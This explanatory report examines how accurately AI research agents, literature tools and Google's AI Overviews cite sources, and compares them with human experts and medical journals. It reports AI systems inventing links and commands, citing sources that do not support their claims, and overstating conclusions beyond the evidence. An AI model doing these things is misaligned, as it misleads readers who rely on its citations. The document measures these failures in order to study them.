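One of AI-Q's reports covered the United States Space Force and its new office for activity between the Earth and the Moon. According to Tavily's summary, the office would share tracking data with NASA and allied countries and put it into joint databases. None of the pages Tavily had found contained either claim. The researcher repeated the claim about databases in its notes and attached the links that came with the summary. The orchestrator then wrote that the Space Force was building up its monitoring "with plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA [space situational awareness] databases", and cited three links.

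The researcher and the orchestrator both passed the test because each accurately repeated what it had received. The links lead to real articles on the right subject, so a reader who skims one might well be satisfied.

An orchestrator can also make an invention harder to spot by summarising it. In a report on cloud computing, AI-Q's researcher made up a procedure for Google's software, including commands that don't exist, and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague sentence about setting limits on a schedule. A reader could soon have found the mistake by trying the commands, but the summary left them out.

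A claim with good support can end up with the wrong source in much the same way. For a report on pension funds, AI-Q's researcher had documents showing that large public pension investors held roughly 6–7% of their assets in infrastructure, and that public pension reserve funds held about 9%. It cited an OECD survey for both figures, but the survey doesn't support them. The orchestrator copied the figures and the citation into the report. A reader who checked the survey might wrongly conclude that AI-Q had invented the figures.

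Sometimes the source doesn't exist. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment research, includes a report that correctly gave the price of a $35 billion takeover but linked to a page that never existed.

### How reliable the tracing is

Twenty questions is a small sample. When Hirsch and colleagues later ran AI-Q on 50 questions, including these 20, its citation support was 64.5%, compared with 58.7% in the 20-question run.

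The labels also depend on GPT-5 mini's judgement. To check them, graduate students labelled 50 of AI-Q's sentences, with two students labelling each sentence and a third settling disagreements. The automatic labels matched the students' final labels exactly in 76% of cases, though with so few sentences the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 88%. The students didn't always agree with each other before the third stepped in, but their agreement was somewhat higher (a kappa of 0.71) than that between the automatic and final labels (0.62).

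An incorrect verdict matters most at the orchestrator, because if GPT-5 mini marks a correct orchestrator sentence as wrong, it ends the trace without checking the researcher's note behind that sentence. The exact shares for each component are therefore uncertain, and the students checked nothing from MS-Agent or TrajectoryKit. But an error rate of one in four among the labels could hardly explain the gap between single-page summaries (0.9%) and notes from several sources (46.6%), so that gap is probably real.

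### Two repairs to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes to AI-Q on the 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with excerpts from the pages the notes cited, so the orchestrator read the system's most reliable material instead of its least reliable. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations". In the table, precision measures how many of the citations are relevant to the sentences they accompany.

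| Version of AI-Q | Citation support | Precision | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Extra instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised citation support by about five points without hurting quality. The standard errors on citation support are three to four points, so luck could account for some of the gain. But all three versions answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more reliable than those errors suggest. The reports scored no worse on quality without the researcher's notes, so the score didn't reflect whatever interpretation the notes added.

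The extra instruction mostly changed the kind of mistake the orchestrator made. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% of its errors to 13%, but citation problems as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%. The share from incomplete citations and reliance on uncited notes must therefore have grown from about 22% to 47%. The orchestrator seems to have added citations as instructed, but often the wrong ones or too few. Hallucinations rose from 30% to 40% of its errors, but since it made fewer errors overall, the number of hallucinations probably changed little.

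Wu reported a bigger gain from a bigger change, which was to replace the component that writes the report. The new one extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline, and drafts each section from those facts, which are still linked to their sources. Using it in three existing systems, with nothing else changed, cut hallucinations by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and the reports included 1.2 to 1.7 times as many of the necessary facts. This fits the finding that much of the damage happens in the last step, when the report is written.

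### Showing the writer more of each source

Replacing notes with excerpts helped AI-Q, and longer excerpts may help more. Chaganti tested this in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (July 2026), using a model with 4 billion parameters that runs on a laptop. The model wrote briefs with citations on 63 research questions, each based on a recent paper about machine learning or language technology. Chaganti varied how much of each source the model could see, from 400 to 1,500 characters.

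When the model saw 400 characters of each source, the cited papers supported 45% of its cited claims. This rose to 58% at 1,500 characters, with most of the gain coming between 400 and 800. At 1,500 characters, the model did equally well whether it found the papers itself or Chaganti supplied the ones human authors had cited. Seeing more text did little to improve coverage, because the search had already missed many relevant papers.

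Two small models scored the support, and both gave higher scores when the excerpts were longer. But 1,500 characters is only about the length of an abstract, and the scores exclude sentences without a citation, which made up more than half of the total.

Larger commercial models often read no more than this. Singha Roy and colleagues found that when writing reports from web searches, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which is in the range where Chaganti's model improved most when given more text.

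The researchers were studying smoothing, their term for drawing a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the sources justify. In one report, a system concluded that three techniques used together would keep a very large model fast, but its sources had only tested each technique separately. A conclusion like this can be unsupported even when every part of the sentence has a good citation.

To detect smoothing, one model extracts a report's main conclusions. A second searches the cited documents for support, and a third searches the same documents for limits and contrary evidence. A judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as a material problem. On the largest of four sets of questions, 29% of Luna's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

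These rates may be too high, because a human reader gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions the judge had flagged. But the reader's and judge's scores were within one point of each other on 93% of a sample of 73, so most disagreements were small.

Singha Roy and colleagues then had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports. For some rewrites the models were given the full text of the cited pages, and for some they were told to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

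| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of the cited pages | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The two changes together did more than either did alone. Even with the full text, a model may leave out the qualifications unless asked for them. Still, these results are more encouraging than the 2025 finding that asking for accuracy made summaries of single papers worse, perhaps because the instructions here were more specific.

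### Checking commercial agents from outside

The companies behind commercial agents don't usually reveal what passes between the components, so auditors have to compare the finished report with its sources. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an early example, SourceCheckup, which generates medical questions, splits a model's answers into separate statements, and checks each statement against the sources the model cited. In an early round, it tested five models on 1,200 questions, producing more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The checking model's verdicts matched the consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

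Most of the five models struggled to give relevant sources. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, SourceCheckup also showed that working links don't guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model can retrieve documents. The article suggests asking of any citation whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Audits have mostly tested the first two.

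The link audit by Rao and colleagues found that commercial agents invent links at very different rates. OpenAI's deep research gave about 41 links per question, and 3.5% of them had probably never existed. Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per question and invented 13.3%. Invented links are easy to remove. When the researchers gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share that failed fell below 1%. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept suggesting links it had already flagged as false.

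Models find it harder to cite a source that supports the claim than to cite one that exists. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on up to 130 questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the pages supported 39% of the cited claims from GPT-5 Mini, 48% from GPT-5.4 and 77% from Claude Opus 4.5, which did best.

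The scoring may have been too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to every earlier sentence that had no citation of its own. Writers often intend this, but background sentences and the writer's own inferences would then count as unsupported claims.

Different ways of counting also make audits hard to compare. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) distinguishes the share of linked claims that are supported from the share of all claims that are supported. If a report makes 100 claims, links 60 of them and has support for 45 of those 60, it scores 75% on the first measure and 45% on the second. Hirsch and colleagues count every sentence that needs a citation, while Chaganti counts only cited claims, so AI-Q's 58.7% and the laptop model's 58% don't mean the two are equally good. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports that 12.5% of statements from GPT-5's deep research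 mode lacked support, a much better result than the 41% Onweller and colleagues found for the later GPT-5.2.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two models could use their search tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and were on the right subject. Onweller and colleagues think the models confuse facts from different sources when they have too many to combine. The researcher agents in AI-Q and MS-Agent may have done the same.

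Longer searches could also produce more ambitious reports, with more specific claims that are harder to support. Singha Roy and colleagues found that systems which cited more documents tended to smooth more, but within any one system the number of documents made almost no difference. So limiting an agent to a few searches may not help, and it would probably make the agent miss more papers. Reading more of each source seems a safer way to improve a report.

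A reference can also be wrong even though its link works. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study by Shin and colleagues, who had three models with web search write 270 cardiology reviews containing 8,050 references. Problems appeared in 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% of those from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of the references with problems, 77% had a valid PubMed number that led to a different article, and only 0.6% were complete fabrications.

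A wrong number doesn't show that a real paper was cited for claims it never made, which is how Yesil Science describes these cases. The model may have meant the right paper and given the wrong number for it. The study also can't rule out a difference in errors between popular and obscure topics, because the difference it found narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The article concludes from this result that popular topics are just as prone to errors as obscure ones.

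Shin and colleagues also tested a method in which a model checks the references one step at a time. On 270 references that experts had already judged, the method caught 60 of the 62 bad ones and wrongly rejected about three of the other 208.

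## Literature systems compared with human experts

Deep research agents often cite sources that don't support their claims, but people do this too. Whether a model's summary is good enough to rely on depends partly on what a researcher would have written instead. Two systems designed for scientific literature, OpenScholar and the older PaperQA2, have done well in direct comparisons with researchers. These results are the best evidence for relying on summaries that models write from search results.

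### How OpenScholar answers a question

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in February 2026) describes a system that searches a store of 45 million open-access papers. The developers split the papers into about 234 million passages of 250 words and attached the paper's title to each. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

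OpenScholar looks for material in three places. It searches the store for the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It also writes keywords, looks them up in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and takes the most cited papers for each. Finally, it runs a web search limited to academic sites. If a paper from the last two searches isn't open access, OpenScholar gets only the abstract.

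The search can return a thousand passages, so a second model reads each one alongside the question and scores its relevance. The system adds some credit for how often the paper has been cited, allows no more than three passages per paper, and passes the top ten to the model that writes the answer. When the researchers removed this ranking step, a combined score for citation accuracy fell from 47.9 to 28.2 in one version of OpenScholar and from 39.5 to 22.9 in another. But the credit for being cited could favour famous papers, as models already do when they cite from memory.

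The writing model drafts an answer, then writes up to three comments on the draft, for example, that it covers only one kind of experiment. If a comment is about missing information, the system searches again. It revises the draft comment by comment, then adds missing citations to claims that need them. When the researchers used this process to make training data, a model that compared the first and final drafts preferred the first about 20% of the time.

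Asai and colleagues tested two versions of OpenScholar, one that used GPT-4o to write and one that used a small open model (8 billion parameters) they had trained for the job. The small version fabricated no references in computer science or biomedicine. GPT-4o with no retrieved papers to work from fabricated 79% of its references in computer science and 95% in biomedicine. (The abstract gives the range as 78–90%, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Both rates are far above the one Linardon and colleagues found for the same model in mental health, perhaps because the OpenScholar questions were narrower.

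OpenScholar's zero rate of invented papers is mostly a result of its design. Each citation is a number that points to a passage the system has retrieved, so it has little opportunity to invent a paper. It can still cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support.

### Experts against experts

The researchers collected 2,967 questions from experts, but the comparison with human answers used only 108 of them, in computer science, physics and biomedicine. Twelve PhD students and postdocs wrote the human answers. All had at least three years of research experience and had published in their fields. They could use ordinary search engines but no AI tools, and they spent an average of 57 minutes on each answer.

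Sixteen experts, including those twelve, then compared the human answers with the models' answers, but nobody judged answers to their own questions. In the table, a citation counts towards precision only if it was both relevant and necessary.

| Writer | Preferred to human | Tie | Human preferred | Words | Papers cited | Citation support | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | | | | 290 | 6.0 | 41.5% | 44.4% |
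| GPT-4o without retrieval | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 281 | 3.8 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| OpenScholar, small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 579 | 21.6 | 43.2% | 42.5% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 716 | 9.8 | 37.1% | 38.0% |

The most quoted figure, 51% for the small model, understates OpenScholar's lead because it counts ties, and experts preferred the human answer only 37% of the time. Without the ties, OpenScholar won 58% of comparisons when it used the small model and 75% when it used GPT-4o. Each answer took less than two minutes and, with the small model, cost about a third of a cent. Both versions use models from 2024, so a system built on the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

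The human writers were experts who were working quickly and not for publication. Their answers fairly represent what a knowledgeable colleague might send you after an hour's reading, but not a published review or the digests by doctors that Peters and Chin-Yee found more faithful than models' summaries.

Models have done much worse against longer human work. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a test of literature review drafts, leading models and agents won 208 of 904 decisive matches against human drafts, or 23.0%. The humans came first on all five criteria, including coverage, which was OpenScholar's biggest advantage over the hour-long answers. An hour may be too short for a person to find as many papers as a search system does. GPT-5.2, the best system overall in the test, is well behind the current leaders, so the gap may have narrowed.

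### What the experts' preference measures

OpenScholar's answers were two to two and a half times as long as the human ones, and people may prefer longer answers just because they look more thorough. To test this, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the OpenScholar answers it had generated to about 333 words. The experts rated the short versions better than or equal to the human answers 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full versions. This is good evidence that length alone doesn't explain the result. The evidence isn't quite complete, because the 75% combines wins and ties, and the researchers didn't shorten the small model's answers.

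Coverage seems to have mattered most to the experts. On five-point scales, the small model's answers scored 0.7 points higher than the human ones for coverage, but 0.3 lower for organisation and 0.4 lower for relevance. The experts still preferred the model's answers overall. Someone new to a subject might well make the same choice, since a rambling answer that cites 20 papers gives them more to follow up than a neat one that cites six.

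Experts' preferences track the accuracy of the citations poorly. Experts rated answers from GPT-4o without retrieval as good as or better than the human expert's in 46% of comparisons, although almost none of its citations supported its claims. Using GPT-4o in OpenScholar instead of the small model raised the win rate from 51% to 70% but made the citations less accurate.

The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, which isn't long enough to open many papers. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have judged the writing more than the facts. Of 59 written explanations that the researchers analysed, 29% mentioned coverage and 9% mentioned citations.

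One question asked how to cool the motion of levitated nanoparticles, tiny particles that physicists hold in place with light. The human answer and OpenScholar's got the same total score, with the human ahead on relevance and OpenScholar ahead on coverage. The evaluator preferred OpenScholar's for its detail, but complained that it cited theoretical papers when introducing experimental techniques. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), which compared AI and human summaries, reports a similar comment from the doctors that the scoring didn't capture the quality of the references.

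Studies of peer review show a similar split between preference and accuracy. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and reviewers at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, but thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers raised significant problems at a higher rate than even the best human reviewer, but more of their points were wrong or unclear. A review that raises a false alarm may still be worth having because the paper's authors can answer it, whereas a false statement in a summary usually has nobody to correct it.

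According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), OpenScholar cites sources as accurately as human experts. The table supports this for the small model, but the model and the experts both scored only 42% to 44%. The scoring was probably too strict, because it treated each sentence separately and could fail one that relied on a citation in the next.

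A model did this scoring too. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) tested a different benchmark and found that a model agreed with researchers 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. When they disagreed, the model was usually more lenient. Since the same scorer marked both OpenScholar and the experts, the comparison between them is more reliable than their individual percentages.

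### Finding one fact in the literature

PaperQA2 came out two months before OpenScholar. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), its developers Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues tested it on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions they wrote about recent biology papers. Each answer had to be in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature.

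PaperQA2 searches for papers, has a model summarise each promising passage and score its relevance, and writes an answer from the best summaries. It can also follow the references in a useful paper, or look for later papers that cite it. Nine people who had PhDs or were studying for them answered the same kinds of questions, with up to a week for each set and access to their institutions' journal subscriptions. Skarlinski and colleagues asked them not to use AI tools, but couldn't enforce this.

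PaperQA2 got 66.0% of the questions right and the people got 67.7%, which is no real difference. But when PaperQA2 gave an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the people, and this is the "superhuman" result. The averages imply about 11 wrong answers per 100 questions for PaperQA2 and about 24 for the people, mainly because PaperQA2 declined to answer more often.

The biologists had a good reason to guess, though, because they earned a bonus for each correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues argue that the same kind of scoring leads language models to guess. If Skarlinski and colleagues had deducted money for wrong answers, the biologists would probably have declined more questions too. The test shows that PaperQA2 could find obscure facts about as often as trained biologists, which was impressive for 2024, but it doesn't show that PaperQA2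 is more careful than biologists can be.

Most of these questions had an answer in a particular paper, and the developers removed those that an AI system or a person could answer from another source. This makes the scoring reliable, but the questions leave out much of what makes reading the literature hard, such as deciding between papers that disagree. The 108 OpenScholar questions were broader, but each came with an answer that an expert had compiled from published papers. Neither test shows much about how the systems handle questions that the literature barely covers.

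The fields tested also helped OpenScholar, since computer science, physics and biomedicine have many open-access papers. But the version of the paper store used in the tests had no papers from after January 2023, and the question writers were asked to cover recent work. OpenScholar had to rely on its other two searches for anything newer.

Later tests confirm that answering research questions takes more than finding the right paper. *AstaBench* (2025) reports that a newer search agent, PaperFinder, did about as well as PaperQA2 on LitQA2. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) used 91 LitQA2 questions whose papers are free to read in full, and removed the multiple-choice options. OpenScholar's small model then got only 34.1% right, about twice GPT-5.4's 17.6% from memory. OpenScholar used Semantic Scholar in this test and may often have had only abstracts, so the result may reflect its access to papers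 as much as its reading of them. Nobody has reported how well people do on these questions without the options.

### How often human citations fail

Skarlinski and colleagues also compared PaperQA2 with Wikipedia. They used PaperQA2 to write articles on 240 human genes that already had a substantial Wikipedia page, at about $4.50 per article. Four experts then graded statements from both sources without knowing which source each statement came from.

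| | PaperQA2's articles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but not supported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

Some of Wikipedia's failures were technicalities. For example, a link to a general database counted as no support, even if a reader could have found the fact there. But PaperQA2 also made fewer substantive mistakes. Among the unsupported statements, Skarlinski and colleagues found 26 in Wikipedia that misread or went beyond their sources, compared with 12 in PaperQA2's articles. The weakness of the comparison is that Wikipedia's volunteers may not be experts, and pages about individual genes probably get little attention. At the time, only 3,639 of about 19,000 human protein-coding genes had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub.

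Medical journals provide a more demanding baseline. Since the 1980s, researchers have been checking whether the sources cited in medical papers support the claims attached to them. They usually count an error as major if the source doesn't support the claim at all. For example, one paper stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have intact immediate memory, and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. Minor errors include writing "42 patients" when the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many studies also count citing a review instead of the original research as an error.

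*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 of these studies and estimated that 25.4% of references had an error and 11.9% had a major one. This overstates the problem, because most of the studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, but a paper often cites the same reference more than once and could cite it wrongly each time. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) divided by the number of times references were cited instead and got 14.5%.

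The best current estimate comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which made the same correction. Across 46 studies and about 32,000 citations, 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and 8.0% had major errors. The drop from 25.4% comes from the new way of counting, not from researchers becoming more careful. Recounting the 28 older studies in the new way gave 17.0%, and the paper found no improvement over four decades. Individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

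About one in six citations in medical papers contains an error, and about one in twelve contains a serious one. About one in seven of the statements with a citation in PaperQA2's gene articles lacked support. By this rough measure, PaperQA2, a 2024 system, cited its sources about as well as medical papers do. The two rates are too close, and the methods too different, to say which is better. The gene test was stricter in one way, since a single bad sentence could fail a statement of several sentences, but more lenient in another, since it had no rule against citing a review.

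General models have more mixed results. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three open models answered unsolved questions in biomedicine. Nearly all the papers they cited were real, but 16% of the citations didn't support the claim according to one judging model, and 11% according to another. Both figures are above the 8.0% rate of major errors in medical journals. But the judges read only titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some support that appears only in the full papers.

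The models also differed widely. DeepSeek V4 cited the wrong paper 13% or 8% of the time, depending on the judge, which is close to the human rate. GLM-5.1 did so more than half the time, though it gave only 97 real citations.

### Which errors a reader will notice

Human errors are not easy to spot, since those in medical journals got past authors, reviewers and editors. Models' errors may be even harder to notice. For *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers had a model choose the papers and write the review. The result "seemed competent" on first reading, but to correct its problems they had to take the review apart and rebuild it, which they describe as slow and tedious.

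One flaw in a model's answer doesn't seem to be a sign of others, whereas a careless human review may also have clumsy writing or missing details. *OpenBioRQ* found no connection between whether an answer cited the wrong paper and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded.

A model's explanation may also persuade experts to accept claims they would otherwise reject. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to look for claims in biology papers that other papers contradict. Experts who read its reasoning and the evidence agreed with 70% of the contradictions it reported. The researchers worried that the reasoning had influenced the experts, so they gave experts a second set of claims with the evidence but without the reasoning. The experts then agreed with PaperQA2 on 60% of the claims and with each other on 76%. The second set included claims that PaperQA2 had not flagged, so the two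 results aren't strictly comparable. But the researchers suspect that PaperQA2 was overconfident, and reading its reasoning could have made the first group more confident in the contradictions it reported.

Checking every citation would solve most of this, but it takes time. Illingworth estimates two minutes per source, so checking the six papers in a typical human answer would take 12 minutes. Checking the 22 papers in an answer from OpenScholar's small model would take about 43 minutes, not much less than the 57 minutes an expert needed to write an answer.

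## Reading AI summaries instead of searching

Most people who read an AI summary probably didn't ask for one. They type a question into Google, and an AI Overview, a short answer written by Google's Gemini model, appears above the ordinary results with links to the pages it cites. Like a deep research agent's report, it summarizes search results, but it is much shorter, and few readers plan to check it. Google reported in 2025 that more than 2 billion people were seeing these overviews.

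### One claim in nine

About one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Petrova (2026) reported the figure in November in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, an article on the website PsyPost. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected the searches that were trending in the United States each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and ran 55,393 of them. An overview appeared for 7,583 (13.7%), and much more often for searches worded as questions (64.7%) than for the rest (9.5%).

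The model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split each overview into individual facts and compared each one with the text of all the pages the overview cited.

| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

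The last three rows add up to the one in nine (11.0% before rounding). One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to its own sources, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. Another named AXS as a seller of Coachella festival tickets, though none of its sources mentioned this. That claim may well be true, so 11% isn't the share of false claims.

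The links supported every claim in only 42% of the overviews, so more than half of the overviews contained at least one claim that a reader couldn't have confirmed from the links.

Two people rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. But the researchers didn't collect the text of social media pages, and many of the unsupported claims were in overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the rate, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. The true rate for these searches is probably between 5% and 11%.

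Just over half of the searches were about sport and another 15% were about entertainment. Science accounted for 2.8%, and some of those searches were probably about the launch of Artemis II, which happened during the study. So the study provides little evidence of how well AI Overviews report the findings of papers.

### How the cited pages compare with ordinary results

Xu and colleagues also compared the websites that the overviews cited with the ordinary results for the same searches. They used a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings by experts and the public. Reuters, for example, scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. Cited links averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the links on the first page of results.

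This seems to favour the overviews, but the first page averaged about 32 links, half of them to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. Few people read that far down, and the comparison changes when it includes only the links near the top.

| Ordinary results included | Their average score | Average score of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three | 0.753 | 0.736 |
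| First five | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First ten | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole first page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

Someone who clicked the first search result would have reached a slightly more credible site than the average one cited by the overview. But the differences near the top are small, and many sites have no credibility score. About 30% of the sites the overviews cited didn't appear on the first page of results, so the overviews draw on more than Google's top results.

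Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources was largely unrelated to how accurately the overviews reported them.

### Health questions

For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026. The questions come from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which doctors listed what a good answer to each question should include or avoid. Google showed AI Overviews for 96.4% of the questions.

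In this comparison, the pages the AI overviews cited scored slightly lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six measures of credibility, such as whether a page names a qualified author and whether it discloses its funding. The overviews cited more commercial health sites, such as WebMD, and fewer government and academic ones.

Citation support was also much worse than in the study of trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Counting those as unsupported lowers the supported share to about 40%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which did not appear on any of the pages it cited.

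Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims, but their sample included only 74 health overviews. Their searches were also short, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a complicated situation. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues appear to have checked each statement only against the pages cited for it. If so, a correct fact with the wrong link would count as supported in the first study but not in the second.

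Whether the advice is right matters more to someone with a medical problem. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the doctors' lists. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. They lost points mostly by leaving things out. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named specific wrong or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one of them.

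Overviews with better citation support were no more accurate. Those without citations scored about the same as the rest on accuracy and completeness combined (40.4% and 39.2%). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer largely from what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and then look for pages that match it. If so, the overview relies more on training than on the search results it appears to summarize.

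An earlier test by the AI company Oumi also found that answers can become more accurate while the linked pages support them less often. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches twice, and the share of accurate answers rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. By these figures, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Google objected that the test questions, which came from an OpenAI benchmark, contained mistakes.

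### How often people click

Few readers would find these problems, because they rarely open the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers 900 American adults who let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of them produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | With a summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
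| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The people in this study chose their own searches, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference. Google tends to show a summary when someone asks a question, and a question such as "when do the clocks change" may need no click even without a summary. Pew Research Center found the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March.

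Later studies give better evidence that AI summaries cause people to click less. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, who found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Pew's figures imply a drop of 47%, so the summaries probably account for most of that drop. In the same experiment, searches that ended without a click rose by 33%, and users were no more satisfied with their results. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, in another 2026 study, estimated that the overviews cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

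Lost clicks also affect the websites that supply the information. At least half of the pages cited in the study by Xu and colleagues carried advertising, which earns money only when people visit.

### What people learn from a summary

People could learn less from an AI summary than from searching, even if the summary is accurate. Melumad and Yun (2025) tested this in seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants in total, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*.

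In the basic design, people learned about a topic with either ChatGPT or Google, then wrote advice on it for a friend and rated how much they had learned. The researchers assessed the depth of their knowledge using these ratings, the opinions of human judges, and software that analysed the advice. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, people who used the chatbot gained shallower knowledge in every experiment. They were also less invested in their advice, which was less informative.

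infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 evaluators read the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They rated the advice from chatbot users as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

In some versions, the researchers gave both groups the same facts, as a single summary for one group and spread over web links for the other. The group that read the summary still developed shallower knowledge. This suggests that the difference arose not only because a ChatGPT summary contains less information than a few web pages.

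This version matters most because missing or wrong facts can't explain its result. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn from the work of searching itself. Someone who reads several pages about growing vegetables has to decide which advice applies to their garden and what to do when two pages disagree. Someone who reads a summary gets the result of those decisions without making them. If Melumad and Yun are right, a more accurate model wouldn't solve the problem.

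Adding links didn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, participants used a version of ChatGPT that gave live web links with its answers. Melumad explains in Gizmodo's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that once people had the summary, they had little motivation to look further. Pew found that 1% of visits led to a click on a cited source, which suggests that people behave the same way outside experiments.

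The results have limits. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the participants had no personal stake in the topics. A person with a new diagnosis might read the summary and then open every link. The research also measured what people felt they had learned and what they wrote soon afterwards, which may differ from what they would remember a month later.

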